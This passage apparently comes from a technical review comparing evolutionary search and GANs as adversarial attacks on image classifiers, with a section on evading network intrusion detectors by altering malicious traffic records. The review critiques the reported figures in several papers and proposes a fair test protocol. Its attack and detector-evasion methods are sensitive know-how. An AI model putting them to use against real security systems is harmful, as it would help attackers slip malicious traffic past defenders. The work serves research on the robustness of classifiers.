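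The attacks altered few pixels, but the changes could be conspicuous because the altered pixels tended to turn black. The rule for making new colours probably explains this. It is the usual differential evolution formula, which adds a scaled difference between two candidates' colours to the colour of a third. But if a candidate has left a pixel unaltered, the program uses black as that candidate's colour instead of the pixel's original colour. When all three have left the pixel unaltered, the new colour is therefore black. Neither score penalises this. Bartlett and colleagues suggest adding the colour difference as a third objective, which could make the clean-up unnecessary.

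### MOSA-GAN

Areia tried to balance attack strength and image quality with a GAN that has two discriminators. One learns to tell real photographs from generated ones. The other learns the features of photographs perturbed by four existing white-box attacks and rewards the generator for reproducing those features. In the final version, called MOSA-GAN, the realism discriminator has a weight of 65% and the adversarial one 35%.

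The photographs came from Imagewoof, a subset of ImageNet containing ten dog breeds. The fooling rate is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong despite classifying the originals correctly. The table shows averages over the four kinds of perturbed training images and five classifiers, with ranges for the quality of Areia's first GAN.

| Model | Weights (realism / adversarial) | Fooling rate | FID | LPIPS |
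|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GAN | One discriminator | 88% | 251–276 | 0.53–0.66 |
| New generator | 100% / 0% | 34% | 23 | 0.16 |
| New generator | 75% / 25% | 62% | 28 | 0.21 |
| MOSA-GAN | 65% / 35% | 76% | 37 | 0.26 |
| New generator | 25% / 75% | 82% | 44 | 0.39 |
| New generator | 0% / 100% | 88% | 51 | 0.49 |

Each increase in the adversarial discriminator's weight raised the fooling rate and worsened both quality scores. MOSA-GAN's weights are one reasonable compromise, but an attacker with different priorities could choose other weights.

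Areia credits the two discriminators and their weights for the improvement over the first GAN, but they explain only part of it. Even with no weight on realism, the new generator fooled the classifiers as often as the first GAN did, and its FID was about a fifth as high, so most of the gain came from other changes in the design. One likely cause is that the new generator receives the photograph itself, whereas the first GAN had to rebuild it from a latent vector. Any attack that starts from a real image has the same advantage in FID.

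In the row with no adversarial weight, classifiers got 34% of the generator's images wrong, even though its training did not reward imitating perturbed images. Part of the fooling rate therefore has little to do with adversarial features. Passing a photograph through the generator evidently destroys some of the detail that separates one dog breed from another, and this probably also explains some of MOSA-GAN's successes.

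The thesis's abstract reports a fooling rate of 89.63%, an LPIPS of 0.23 and an FID of 0.25. The actual FID is 25, which Areia divided by 100 for the charts. The three figures are the best values from different settings. As the perturbations in the training images grew, the fooling rate generally rose and both quality scores worsened, so the highest fooling rate and the lowest FID almost certainly belong to different images.

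### What people see

Xiao and colleagues tested the realism of AdvGAN's images on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used 100 photographs of 299 by 299 pixels and an altered copy of each that fooled Inception-v3. Workers saw both versions of a photograph for two seconds and then had unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Fifty workers made 500 choices in total, at most 20 each, and picked the adversarial image in 49.4% of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

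With 500 choices, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 45% and 54%. Even at the lower end, the workers could hardly tell which image was real.

The tight limit probably explains much of this result. No pixel value could change by more than 0.01, a fifth of the 0.05 that GenAttack, Square Attack and many other evolutionary attacks use on ImageNet. Random noise of the same size might have passed the test too, but Xiao and colleagues didn't include it or any rival attack for comparison. They also didn't show workers the CIFAR-10 images, where the limit was about three times as high, or the MNIST images, where it was 30 times as high. The test shows that a GAN can fool a classifier with changes that people don't notice, but not that these changes are harder to see than an evolutionary algorithm's would be under the same limit.

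In *The Generation of Visually Credible Adversarial Examples with Genetic Algorithms*, Bradley and Blossom (2023) built a genetic algorithm to make adversarial images that look close to the originals to people, and tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People in their survey found its images more similar to the originals than those made by existing methods, although the existing methods were faster.

Khormali and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize the true class of an adversarial image. They showed 70 people ten adversarial images from each of four datasets, asked whether they could interpret each image, and had them choose a label from a list.

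| Images | Could interpret the image | Chose the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| MNIST digits | 96.0% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 88.8% |
| Traffic signs | 85.1% | 73.6% |

The low result for traffic signs is weak evidence about the attack, because participants had 43 signs to choose from and 16 of them gave up on that part, some because they did not know the signs. The study also lacked unaltered images for comparison, which it needed because people misread ordinary pictures too. By majority vote, Song and colleagues' workers identified 99.6% of real MNIST digits correctly. This suggests that FAQ made some digits harder to read, but a majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so the seven-point gap probably overstates the effect. Khormali and colleagues also don't report separate results for images made with and without the quality measures, so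 we can't tell whether those measures helped people recognize the images.

An adversarial image must fool the classifier and keep its true class, so an attack's real success rate is the share of its images that do both. If 95% of the images fool the classifier and 80% keep their true class, that share is between 75% and 80%. To find the exact figure, researchers have to check whether each image that fools the classifier keeps its true class, as Song and colleagues did.

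Most studies skip this check and assume that the image still shows its original class. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no test with people, but many of their attacks changed fewer than 200 of 50,176 pixels, which would rarely hide an animal. Chitic and colleagues also only predict that people would still recognise their images, which is plausible because the changes are small. The assumption fails for Areia's first GAN, which had a fooling rate of 88% but produced pictures whose content was often unrecognisable, so many of the counted errors were not real misclassifications.

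## What did studies that tested both methods find?

Studies that test both methods are rare, and none shows which is the stronger attack on images. A 2023 image study measured an evolutionary attack, but the GANs it discussed make ordinary pictures, not adversarial ones. A 2020 study ran a genetic algorithm and a GAN against the same eleven classifiers, but the classifiers sorted network traffic records rather than images.

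### DESapsDE and three ordinary GANs

Pavate, Bansode and colleagues (2023) introduced DESapsDE in *Associative Discussion Among Generating Adversarial Samples Using Evolutionary Algorithm and Samples Generated Using GAN*. This attack is based on differential evolution (DE) and needs only class probabilities from the network. They report that it reduced the confidence of a ResNet50 to 13.09%, a DenseNet to 23.1% and a WideResNet to 30.34%, with an FID of 16.45. The abstract doesn't give the success rate, the dataset, the number of images, the limit on changes to the images, the number of queries or the networks' confidence before the attack.

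A classifier can have low confidence in the true class and still label the image correctly. Suppose a classifier with ten classes gives a picture of a cat 13.09% for "cat". If the other nine classes share the remaining 86.91% equally, each gets 9.66%, and the label is still "cat". But if "dog" gets 80%, the attack has succeeded. If 13.09%, 23.1% and 30.34% are average probabilities of the true class, each is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 100%. A classifier can also be wrong at higher confidence, for example with 45% for "cat" and 50% for "dog".

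"Confidence" might mean accuracy here. ResNet50 would then have mislabelled 86.91% of the images, including any that it got wrong before the attack.

The FID does not help to rank DESapsDE against GANs either. DE attacks normally alter existing photographs, and if DESapsDE does too, it has an advantage over a network that has to generate the whole image.

Pavate and colleagues name three GANs: ACGAN, DCGAN and SAGAN. ACGAN is the class-conditional type that Song and colleagues used, DCGAN builds its images with convolutional layers, and SAGAN adds self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image. Training rewards all three for realistic images and doesn't involve a target classifier. If a classifier mislabels one of their images, the image may be poor or ambiguous, so counting such errors would partly measure the quality of the GAN's images.

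Pavate and colleagues observe that GANs differ from methods for making adversarial samples, and suggest using GANs for defence. A suitable comparison for DESapsDE would have been a GAN attack that involves the target classifier, such as AdvGAN or the modified versions of ACGAN that the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes.

### Population resizing and some puzzling success rates

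DESapsDE is probably named after self-adaptive population sizing, which two of its developers had used before. In *Evolutionary Algorithm With Self-Learning Strategy for Generation of Adversarial Samples*, Pavate and Bansode (2022) let the DE population change size during an attack.

The one-pixel attack keeps 400 candidates throughout, so 100 generations take 40,000 queries, plus 400 for the starting population. If the population shrank steadily from 400 to 40, it would average 220 candidates, and 100 generations would take about 22,000 queries. Enlarging the population helps against premature convergence, because new random candidates restore its diversity. *A study of adaptive population sizing in a self-adaptive differential evolution* describes both adding and removing candidates as ways to improve diversity. Pavate and Bansode write that their scheme speeds up convergence, but their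 abstract doesn't give the resizing rule or a comparison with a fixed population.

It does include success rates for six networks:

| Network | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 60.07% | 85.13% |
| DenseNet | 54.11% | 63.67% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 68.00% |
| Network in Network | 97% | 33.37% |
| WideResNet50 | 99% | 24.40% |
| Pure CNN | 97% | 19.96% |

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, because the label the attacker chose is wrong. The untargeted success rate therefore cannot be lower than the targeted rate if both attacks use the same images and limits and search thoroughly. Yet for the last three networks, the untargeted rate is 64 to 77 percentage points lower.

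Mistakes that WideResNet50 made before the attack cannot explain the gap between 24.40% in the untargeted test and 99% in the targeted test. Suppose the untargeted test used only images that the network had classified correctly, as *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* does, while the targeted test also counted images that were wrong from the start. To produce that gap, the network would have had to mislabel 98.7% of the images before the attack.

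The fitness function could explain individual cases. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the untargeted one-pixel attack selects only for a lower probability of the true class. For example, one altered cat picture might get 30% for "cat" and 25%, 25% and 20% for three other classes, while another gets 40% for "cat" and 55% for "dog". The untargeted attack would select the first, which fails because "cat" is still the top class, while an attack targeting "dog" would select the second, which succeeds. But to explain the WideResNet50 result, this would have to happen on about three images in four, which is hard to believe.

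Different ways of counting could explain more. If Pavate and Bansode counted an image as fooled when any of nine targeted attacks worked, as Su and colleagues did, each image had nine chances instead of one. The targeted attacks may also have changed more pixels, which greatly raised success rates in tests by Lin and colleagues. Neither explanation accounts for why the other three networks show the normal order.

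The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the two figures for three of the networks. Swapping them back would put all six networks in the normal order. However, the printed untargeted rate for Network in Network, 33.37%, is close to the 35.2% that Su and colleagues found for untargeted one-pixel attacks on the same type of network. If Pavate and Bansode also changed one pixel, the untargeted figure looks right and the targeted one looks far too high. Until the settings behind the figures are clear, neither column reliably measures what population resizing achieves.

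### A genetic algorithm against a GAN on network traffic

Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian (2020) compared both methods as attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and flags anything malicious. The attacks altered records of malicious traffic so that a classifier would label them normal. The evasion rate is the share of these altered records that the classifier labeled normal.

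The records came from two public datasets: NSL-KDD, with 12,828 malicious test records, and the newer UNSW-NB15, with 45,328. Most features had to stay fixed because changing them, for instance by switching the protocol, would break the connection. The attacks could change 29 features in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15. Many of these could only increase, since an attacker can pad a transmission with empty packets but cannot safely shorten it. Alhajjar and colleagues did not try to keep the changes small, because people notice even large changes to traffic data less easily than changes to a picture.

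The genetic algorithm ran a separate search for each record, with a population of 100. Its fitness function was the probability of "normal" according to a voting classifier that combined a support vector machine, a decision tree, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours. Each search stopped after 1,000 generations, or earlier if five generations brought almost no improvement.

The GAN's generator took a malicious record with some added noise and returned new values for the changeable features. The discriminator learned partly from the same voting classifier, so it worked more like a copy of the detector than a test of realism. The paper's text and pseudocode give different rules for training it. In the text, the discriminator learns to label a record malicious only if it and the voting classifier both label it malicious. In the pseudocode, it learns to label a record malicious whenever the two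 agree, even if both label it normal. The second rule would penalise the generator for succeeding, so the GAN's results may depend on which rule the program used.

For a baseline, Alhajjar and colleagues used random search, which made 250 attempts per record, each changing up to 15 features at random, and recorded the best score. They then tested all the altered records on eleven classifiers, the four from the voting classifier and seven others. The table shows average evasion rates, with separate averages for the two groups:

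| Dataset and classifiers | Unaltered | Genetic algorithm | GAN | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, all eleven | 36.83% | 65.92% | 66.40% | 58.31% |
| NSL-KDD, four in the fitness | 39.5% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 71.8% |
| NSL-KDD, seven others | 35.3% | 53.8% | 65.1% | 50.6% |
| UNSW-NB15, all eleven | 5.00% | 73.71% | 49.85% | 63.17% |
| UNSW-NB15, four in the fitness | 9.3% | 84.9% | 38.7% | 55.2% |
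| UNSW-NB15, seven others | 2.5% | 67.3% | 56.2% | 67.7% |

Across all eleven classifiers, the two methods tie on NSL-KDD, and the genetic algorithm leads by 24 points on UNSW-NB15. Alhajjar and colleagues acknowledge that much of the genetic algorithm's success comes from the four classifiers that made up its fitness function. On the other seven, the GAN leads by 11 points on NSL-KDD, and the genetic algorithm leads by 11 on UNSW-NB15.

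The gap on UNSW-NB15 comes from a single classifier, linear discriminant analysis, which failed to detect 84.89% of the genetic algorithm's records but only 7.21% of the GAN's. Across the other six classifiers, the share that went undetected averaged 64.4% for both methods.

The genetic algorithm clearly beat random search on the models it had optimised against, but hardly any of that advantage carried over to the seven other classifiers. Against those, random search did slightly better than the genetic algorithm on UNSW-NB15 and only three points worse on NSL-KDD. Particle swarm optimisation, which Alhajjar and colleagues also tested, averaged 57.13% and 63.23% over all eleven classifiers, almost the same as random search.

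A gradient boosting classifier let through 32.03% of the unaltered NSL-KDD records and 66.01% of those from the GAN, but only 6.46% of those from the genetic algorithm and 1.02% of those from the particle swarm. The two searches had evidently found changes that evaded the voting classifier but made the traffic easier for gradient boosting to detect.

More than a third of the malicious records in NSL-KDD passed as normal without any changes, which also makes every method look stronger than it was. A fair test would have excluded, for each classifier, the malicious records it already labeled as normal.

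Alhajjar and colleagues do not compare queries, but their settings suggest that the GAN needed far fewer. If the genetic algorithm scored its whole population in each generation, it needed at least 600 evaluations per record, or about 7.7 million for NSL-KDD. Random search needed 3.2 million. The GAN trained for 3,000 steps on batches of 50, so it submitted about 150,000 altered records to the voting classifier, plus the benign ones. It matched the genetic algorithm's average on NSL-KDD with a small fraction of the evaluations.

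These results are weak evidence about images. Random changes to 23 or 29 features can cover a good part of the possibilities, but they can't do so for the 150,528 values of a photograph. The attacks also had no limit on the size of a change and didn't need to preserve how anything looks, and with two classes there was only one wrong answer. The danger of testing an attack on the same models that guided it does apply to images.

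### Newer image studies test one method at a time

No image study seems to have used the same protocol to compare an evolutionary search with a GAN built to make adversarial images. Recent papers on each method mostly compare a new version with an older one and with gradient attacks.

*MoCo-EA* (2026) changes only the crossover step of a standard evolutionary attack. It takes children from a curve that joins two parents instead of mixing the parents' values one by one. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the new version succeeded almost every time within a handful of generations, while the standard one typically needed hundreds and often failed when the limit was on the $L_2$ size or on the sum of all changes. This is better evidence for crossover than the earlier experiments with DE. However, those few generations may still involve a lot of computation if finding each curve takes many evaluations.

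Among GAN methods, *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) reports higher success rates than AdvGAN and several gradient attacks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, particularly when the images had to transfer to another network. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) also does better than AdvGAN in most of its tests, but its lead can depend on the perturbation limit. In one test of transfer between two Inception networks, PAR-AdvGAN succeeded 27.1% of the time at a perturbation rate of 8, compared with 13.9% for AdvGAN. AdvGAN did better at a rate of 9 (38.9% against 35.2%) and at a rate of 10 (43.2% against 41.4%).

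Papers on both methods use gradient attacks for comparison, but this common reference can be used to rank the two methods only if the gradient attacks ran under the same conditions in each paper. Small differences in those conditions matter a great deal, as the two sets of AdvGAN results on defended networks showed.

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses both methods on images, but as parts of one attack.

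*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a shared protocol. The study used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs against eleven networks, with a fixed query budget and FID as one measure of quality. Its six query attacks included NES, which is an evolution strategy, and Square Attack, and they ran in the latent space of a diffusion model. The method turns a photograph into a noisy latent image, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, the attack adjusts the latent image according to the target network's scores.

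With 720 queries per image, this attack reduced the networks' average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The strongest transfer attack reduced it to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0, but the two attacks had different information because the transfer attack never queried the target. Chen and colleagues also tried steering the diffusion model towards whichever wrong class the target currently ranked highest. This took one more query per step and lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points, depending on the attack, but it could introduce visible features of the wrong class. Testing AdvGAN under the same protocol, with its training queries counted in the budget, would provide much of the missing comparison.

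Poor reporting also makes it hard to compare the two methods using published work. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and rated 28 of them reproducible, but found full code for only two. DE is the most common search method in these studies. Morshed and colleagues take this as a sign that DE is popular, not that it is strong, because the datasets, networks and test procedures differ so much. The attacks they catalogue from these studies include gradient methods and many kinds of evolutionary search, but no GAN.

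### A test that would settle the comparison

A test comparing the two methods should use CMA-ES on a coarse grid as the evolutionary attack, since it did best in the targeted tests by Qiu and colleagues. The GAN attack should use a generator trained to fool the target, such as AdvGAN with dynamic distillation. If the test covers many target classes, the generator should take the class as an input, as AI-GAN does. The test also needs two simpler attacks for comparison. A random search with the same grid and budget would show whether evolution improves on random sampling, and a generator trained without a discriminator would show whether the GAN setup contributes to AdvGAN's results.

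Both methods should have access to the target's class scores but no other information about the target. They should also have the same training images and surrogate network, with no limits on how they use them. CMA-ES could then start from a perturbation that already fools the surrogate. The test should therefore also record how many of these starting images fool the target before the search begins, to separate the benefit of the search from that of the starting perturbation.

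Researchers should tune both methods with equal effort, using images that are not in the final test. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) used a grid of 135 combinations for NES alone, covering three noise scales, three population sizes, three learning rates and five momentum values.

A thousand photographs would be enough to compare the two methods, provided that every target network classifies them correctly and the wrong class for each targeted attack is fixed in advance. The generator must not have been trained on these photographs. The target networks should include a convolutional network, a transformer and an adversarially trained network. Results on networks that the attacks never queried should go in a separate table, so that readers don't confuse transfer attacks with direct ones.

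Zheng and colleagues vary the largest permitted change from 0.01 to 0.08 in steps of 0.01. Testing both methods over the same range would show whether one performs better only when changes are small.

The query budget should include every query that either method sends to the target model, including those used to train the generator. Training a generator is worthwhile only if it is then used on many images, so the test has to be repeated with different numbers of images.

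Comparing average queries over successful attacks alone would be misleading here. Suppose one attack fools 500 easy images with an average of 300 queries each. A second attack fools the same images with an average of 200, plus 400 difficult images with an average of 5,000. The second attack fools more images and needs fewer queries on the shared ones, but its overall average is 2,333. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* avoids this problem by comparing queries on the images that the weakest attack fooled. On those images, its method needed 91% fewer queries than NES. The comparison here should use the images that both the evolutionary and GAN attacks fooled, and also report total queries for all images, including failures.

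An image should count as a successful attack only if the target model misclassifies it and at least three of five viewers, who do not know which method made it, still name the original class. The viewers should also see unaltered photographs for comparison. Morshed and colleagues list success rate, query count or running time, perceptual similarity and the shift in confidence as good practice for one-pixel attacks, but the shift in confidence is useful only alongside the success rate.

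Because both methods attack the same photographs, the test can compare them image by image. Suppose only CMA-ES fools the target on 90 of the 1,000 photographs, only the generator does on 60, and both succeed or both fail on each of the other 850. CMA-ES then leads by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. That margin covers only chance in the choice of photographs. Retraining the generator from a different random start can change its results on all of them at once, so each method needs several complete runs.

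The main result would be the share of real successes at each total number of queries, for each number of images. If CMA-ES leads for ten images and the generator leads for ten thousand, the number of images at which the lead changes would be a measured break-even point. Current estimates of that point rely on assumptions about how much training the generator needs.

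## Can evolutionary search and a GAN be combined?

An evolutionary algorithm can search a GAN's latent space for vectors whose images fool a classifier. The GAN makes each candidate look roughly like a real picture. TREMBA instead trains a generator to perturb photographs, then uses an evolution strategy to adjust the perturbation for a network that was not used to train the generator.

Evolution can also help build the GAN itself. In *Evolutionary Generative Adversarial Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2018) evolve a population of generators by training copies with different objectives and keeping the best. They aim for stable training and good ordinary images, not attacks.

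### Evolving a generator's input

A latent-space attack usually goes through these steps:

1. Draw a population of random latent vectors.
2. Give each vector to the generator, together with the class that the image should show.
3. Submit the images to a classifier and compute a fitness from its output.
4. Select the better vectors, recombine and mutate them, and return to step 2.

The vectors in the studies below have 80 to 128 numbers, compared with 784 pixels in an MNIST digit and 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Mutating one number can also change the whole picture coherently, for instance by slanting a digit. The indirect encoding of Nguyen and colleagues has a similar effect.

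Zhao and colleagues had already searched a latent space, but they sampled random vectors at growing distances from a starting point. Evolutionary search instead uses near misses to choose where to look next. In an early attack of this kind, aimed at fingerprint readers, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) used CMA-ES to find latent vectors for artificial fingerprints that match as many people as possible. *Evolutionary latent space search for driving human portrait generation* (2022) applies the same kind of search outside attacks, to find StyleGAN vectors that produce faces with chosen attributes.

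These attacks do not start from an original photograph, so the true class is the one the attacker requests from the generator. If the attacker requests a "three", any other label from the classifier counts as a success. This measure is valid only if the generated image shows a three.

### GLASSE

Clare and Correia (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Examples through Latent Space Exploration of Generative Adversarial Networks*, left the classifier out of the fitness altogether. Their method, GLASSE, uses the GAN's discriminator $D$ instead:

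$$\text{fitness}(z) = 1 - \big|\mathcal{L}_D(G(z)) - 0.5\big|$$

$\mathcal{L}_D$ is the discriminator's loss on the generated image. A loss of 0.62 gives a fitness of 0.88, and a loss of 0.5 gives the maximum of 1. Clare and Correia chose 0.5 to get images on the border between real and fake, because such images may also confuse a classifier. If the discriminator gave an image exactly a 50% chance of being real, its loss would be about 0.69, so at a loss of 0.5 the discriminator leans slightly to one side.

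Clare and Correia tested GLASSE on MNIST with a genetic algorithm that ran for 40 generations with 100 vectors of 128 numbers each. After the search, a separate classifier with 99.25% accuracy labelled the images. An image entered the pool of candidate adversarial samples if its discriminator loss was within 0.01 of the target and the classifier assigned a wrong digit a probability above 50%. They then tested the pool on two networks from Carlini and Wagner's work, an ordinary one and one with defensive distillation, an early defence that trains a network on another network's softened outputs.

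Images in the pool fooled the ordinary network 82.01% of the time and the distilled one 83.49%, averaged over 15 runs. All of these images had already fooled one classifier. Each run produced 40,000 images across all ten digits, and on average only 616 of them entered the pool. About 505 of those fooled the ordinary network, or 1.3% of all the images the search produced.

The high transfer rate may also be a bad sign. If the generator is asked for a zero and draws a six, all three networks will classify it as a six, and GLASSE will count two successful attacks. Song and colleagues' MNIST images, whose class people had confirmed, transferred much less well. Clare and Correia acknowledge that their pool contains wrong digits and images of pure noise, but consider them rare. Their evidence is a map that places similar images close together. The generated images fall inside the existing clusters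 of digits, but a six drawn in place of a zero would too.

Strong mutations may explain the noise. In every child, each number in the vector has a 10% chance of changing by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3, compared with 1 for the starting numbers. After ten generations, each number would have changed once on average. Unless selection prevented it, the vectors would then be about three times as long as those the generator was trained on, and a generator's output for such inputs is unpredictable.

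In the runs for the digit zero, hardly any possible adversarial samples appeared in the first three generations, and the most appeared between generations 27 and 39. The number of samples therefore changed as the search ran, but Clare and Correia did not compare this search with one that mutates vectors and ignores fitness.

### Putting the classifier in the fitness

Nesmachnow and Toutouh use the classifier's output to guide the search. Each candidate is a latent vector, with 100 numbers for MNIST and 80 for CIFAR-10, and every number starts as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The operators are standard:

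- Selection draws three candidates and takes the fittest as a parent.
- Two-point crossover exchanges the stretch of numbers between two random positions.
- Mutation adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- Parents and children compete for places in the next generation.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh chose the other settings by testing combinations of population size, number of generations, crossover rate and mutation rate, with 30 runs for each. The best population size was 50 for MNIST and 100 for CIFAR-10, and both searches ran for 400 generations. They attacked a multi-layer network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST and a ResNet56 with 94.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

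They compared two fitness functions. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the classifier's highest and second-highest probabilities for the image, and $c_k$ its probability for the class $k$ that the generator was asked to draw. Then

$$f_1(z) = 1 - p_1, \qquad f_2(z) = (1 - |p_1 - p_2|) + (1 - c_k)$$

$f_1$ rewards an unsure classifier. $f_2$ rewards a close race between the top two classes and a low probability for the requested one. The table applies both to some invented outputs for an image requested as a "three":

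| Classifier's output | Fooled? | $f_1$ | $f_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "three" 0.98, "nine" 0.01 | No | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| "three" 0.50, "nine" 0.46 | No | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| "nine" 0.48, "three" 0.42 | Yes | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| "nine" 0.50, "five" 0.48, "three" 0.01 | Yes | 0.50 | 1.97 |
| "nine" 0.95, "three" 0.02 | Yes | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The last image is the most convincing attack, but both functions rank it below the second, which the classifier labels correctly. $f_1$ reaches its maximum of 0.9 when the classifier gives all ten classes 10% each, which is a sensible output for an image that shows none of them. $f_2$ at least moves the search away from the requested class.

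$f_2$ found more attacks overall:

| Images | Attacks with $f_1$ | Share | Attacks with $f_2$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 359,572 | 24% | 523,273 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,321,268 | 58% | 2,990,348 | 75% |

The attacks found with $f_2$ also made the classifier more confident in the wrong class. When the generator drew aeroplanes, 74% of these attacks gave the wrong class a probability of more than 50%, compared with 27% of those found with $f_1$.

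The success rate varied greatly between digits. If each digit accounted for a tenth of the images, $f_2$ fooled the classifier with 72% of the threes but only 1.1% of the nines. The classifier read most of the misclassified threes as nines. On CIFAR-10 the range was narrower, from about 61% for trucks to 90% for aeroplanes.

### The comparison with local search

Nesmachnow and Toutouh tested whether evolution helped by running a multistart local search in the same latent space with the same number of evaluations. This search keeps one vector, changes it with the same Gaussian mutation, and restarts elsewhere after 1,000 evaluations without improvement. Both methods used $f_2$.

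| Images | Evolutionary algorithm | Local search | Gain as printed | Gain over local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 523,273 | 410,017 | 21.64% | 27.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,990,348 | 2,193,465 | 26.65% | 36.3% |

The paper calculates its reported gains by dividing the difference between the two counts by the evolutionary algorithm's count. To measure the gain over local search, it should divide by the local search's count, so it understates its result.

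Evolution found more attacks for every class. For the digit six, it found 2.6 times as many, although the difference was smaller than the usual variation between runs. For the digit one, it found only 9% more.

Still, local search found 78% as many attacks as evolution on MNIST and 73% as many on CIFAR-10, so most of the success came from searching this latent space, not from the choice of search method. The way attacks were counted may also favour evolution, because a population that has settled around a successful vector can keep producing close variants that each count as another attack, while local search leaves its position whenever it restarts. On CIFAR-10, mean fitness stopped rising after about 50 of the 400 generations, which is consistent with the population settling early.

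### What 35% and 75% measure

Most success rates for other attacks measure something different. GenAttack's rate, for example, is the share of original images for which it eventually found an adversarial version. Nesmachnow and Toutouh stored every image the search generated and calculated the share that fooled the classifier. By that method, a GenAttack run that stopped at its first success after 804 queries, its median on CIFAR-10, would score about 0.12%.

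The search found 1,698 misread nines in 30 runs, an average of 57 per run. If each run produced at least one, every attempt to fool the classifier with a nine succeeded, even though only 1.1% of the images fooled it.

Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, report success rates both per image and per pair of classes, and the two can rank attacks in opposite orders. They searched the latent spaces of class-conditional GANs for images of one class that the classifier would assign to another chosen class, with 650 queries for each of 20 pairs. On MNIST, 35% of the images made by natural evolution strategies (NES) succeeded, but NES found no successful image for a quarter of the pairs. The paper's own method, ATLAS, succeeded with 27% of its images but found at least one for 95% of the pairs. ATLAS builds a statistical model of the attack score across the latent space and uses it to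 choose its next queries, so it is not an evolutionary method.

The totals behind the 35% and 75% are also lower than the stated settings suggest. With 30 runs for each of ten classes, those settings should produce about 6 million digits and 12 million CIFAR-10 images. The paper counts 1.5 million digits, and its CIFAR-10 percentages imply about 4 million images. The smaller totals may leave out candidates that survived unchanged from one generation to the next. If the larger totals were right, the rates would be about 9% and 25%.

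Nesmachnow and Toutouh compare their success rates with over 60% for a genetic algorithm that perturbs CIFAR-10 images, and with 25–30% for GLASSE on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The GLASSE figures must be a mistake, since Clare and Correia tested it only on MNIST and left other datasets to future work.

### Do the images still show the right class?

Nesmachnow and Toutouh required that people be able to classify the images correctly, and write that all the generated images met this requirement. They describe no test with people, and nobody could have inspected millions of images individually. The examples they print, such as clear threes that the classifier labels as nines with 98% or 99% probability, show that some of the images are good adversarial samples, but not how many.

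The question matters more here than for attacks that make small changes to a photograph. Both fitness functions reward ambiguity, and a shape halfway between a three and a nine is ambiguous to people too. The search also has no original image to stay close to and no stated limit on how far a vector may move from the region where the generator works well. Adding a discriminator term to the fitness could discourage noise, but it would not penalize a perfect nine in place of a three unless it also checked the requested class.

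ATLAS restricts its vectors to a box around the centre of the latent space, but its images still raise doubts. When the generator drew stingrays and the target class was the great white shark, the successful images all showed open ocean. Other images that the classifier labelled as goldfish contained petals or feathers. Gibson and colleagues treat the ImageNet results mainly as clues to which features the classifier relies on, whether or not the images are realistic.

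### How often do unsearched GAN images fool a classifier?

No generator is perfect, so a classifier will mislabel some of its images without any attack. If it mislabeled 30% of them, a search that raised the rate to 35% would have achieved little. Neither GLASSE nor Nesmachnow and Toutouh report this baseline rate, though the latter chose GANs whose images classifiers usually label as intended, which should keep it low.

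The random sampling in Gibson and colleagues' experiments gives an idea of its size. The table shows the average number of successful images out of 650, with the average distance between them in brackets.

| Images and classifier | Random vectors | NES |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary LeNet-5 | 1.2 (2.25) | 225.9 (1.14) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10.9 (2.24) | 282.6 (1.24) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 15.3 (4.48) | 144.6 (2.43) |

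On MNIST, random vectors succeeded 0.2% of the time when the target was one chosen wrong class. If the 20 pairs were typical, roughly 1.7% of random digits might be misread as any of the nine wrong classes. Nesmachnow and Toutouh found a rate of 35%, which is so much higher that their search almost certainly caused most of the misreadings, even though they used a different generator and classifier.

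The CIFAR-10 baseline is less certain. The same calculation gives about 15%, but the adversarially trained classifier was right on only 60.75% of real CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94.4% for the ResNet56, so it should make far more ordinary mistakes. Gibson and colleagues also drew their random vectors uniformly from the box, which is not how a generator normally gets its input.

NES found 9 to 188 times as many successful images as random sampling did. But going by the distances in the table, its images were only about half as far apart, so many of them were probably close variants of the same few mistakes.

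### TREMBA

Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, introduced TREMBA, which attacks existing photographs and keeps a strict limit on the change. Its generator has two parts. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses a photograph into a short vector $z$, the embedding, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns this vector into a perturbation:

$$z = \mathcal{E}(x), \qquad \delta = \epsilon \tanh(\mathcal{D}(z))$$

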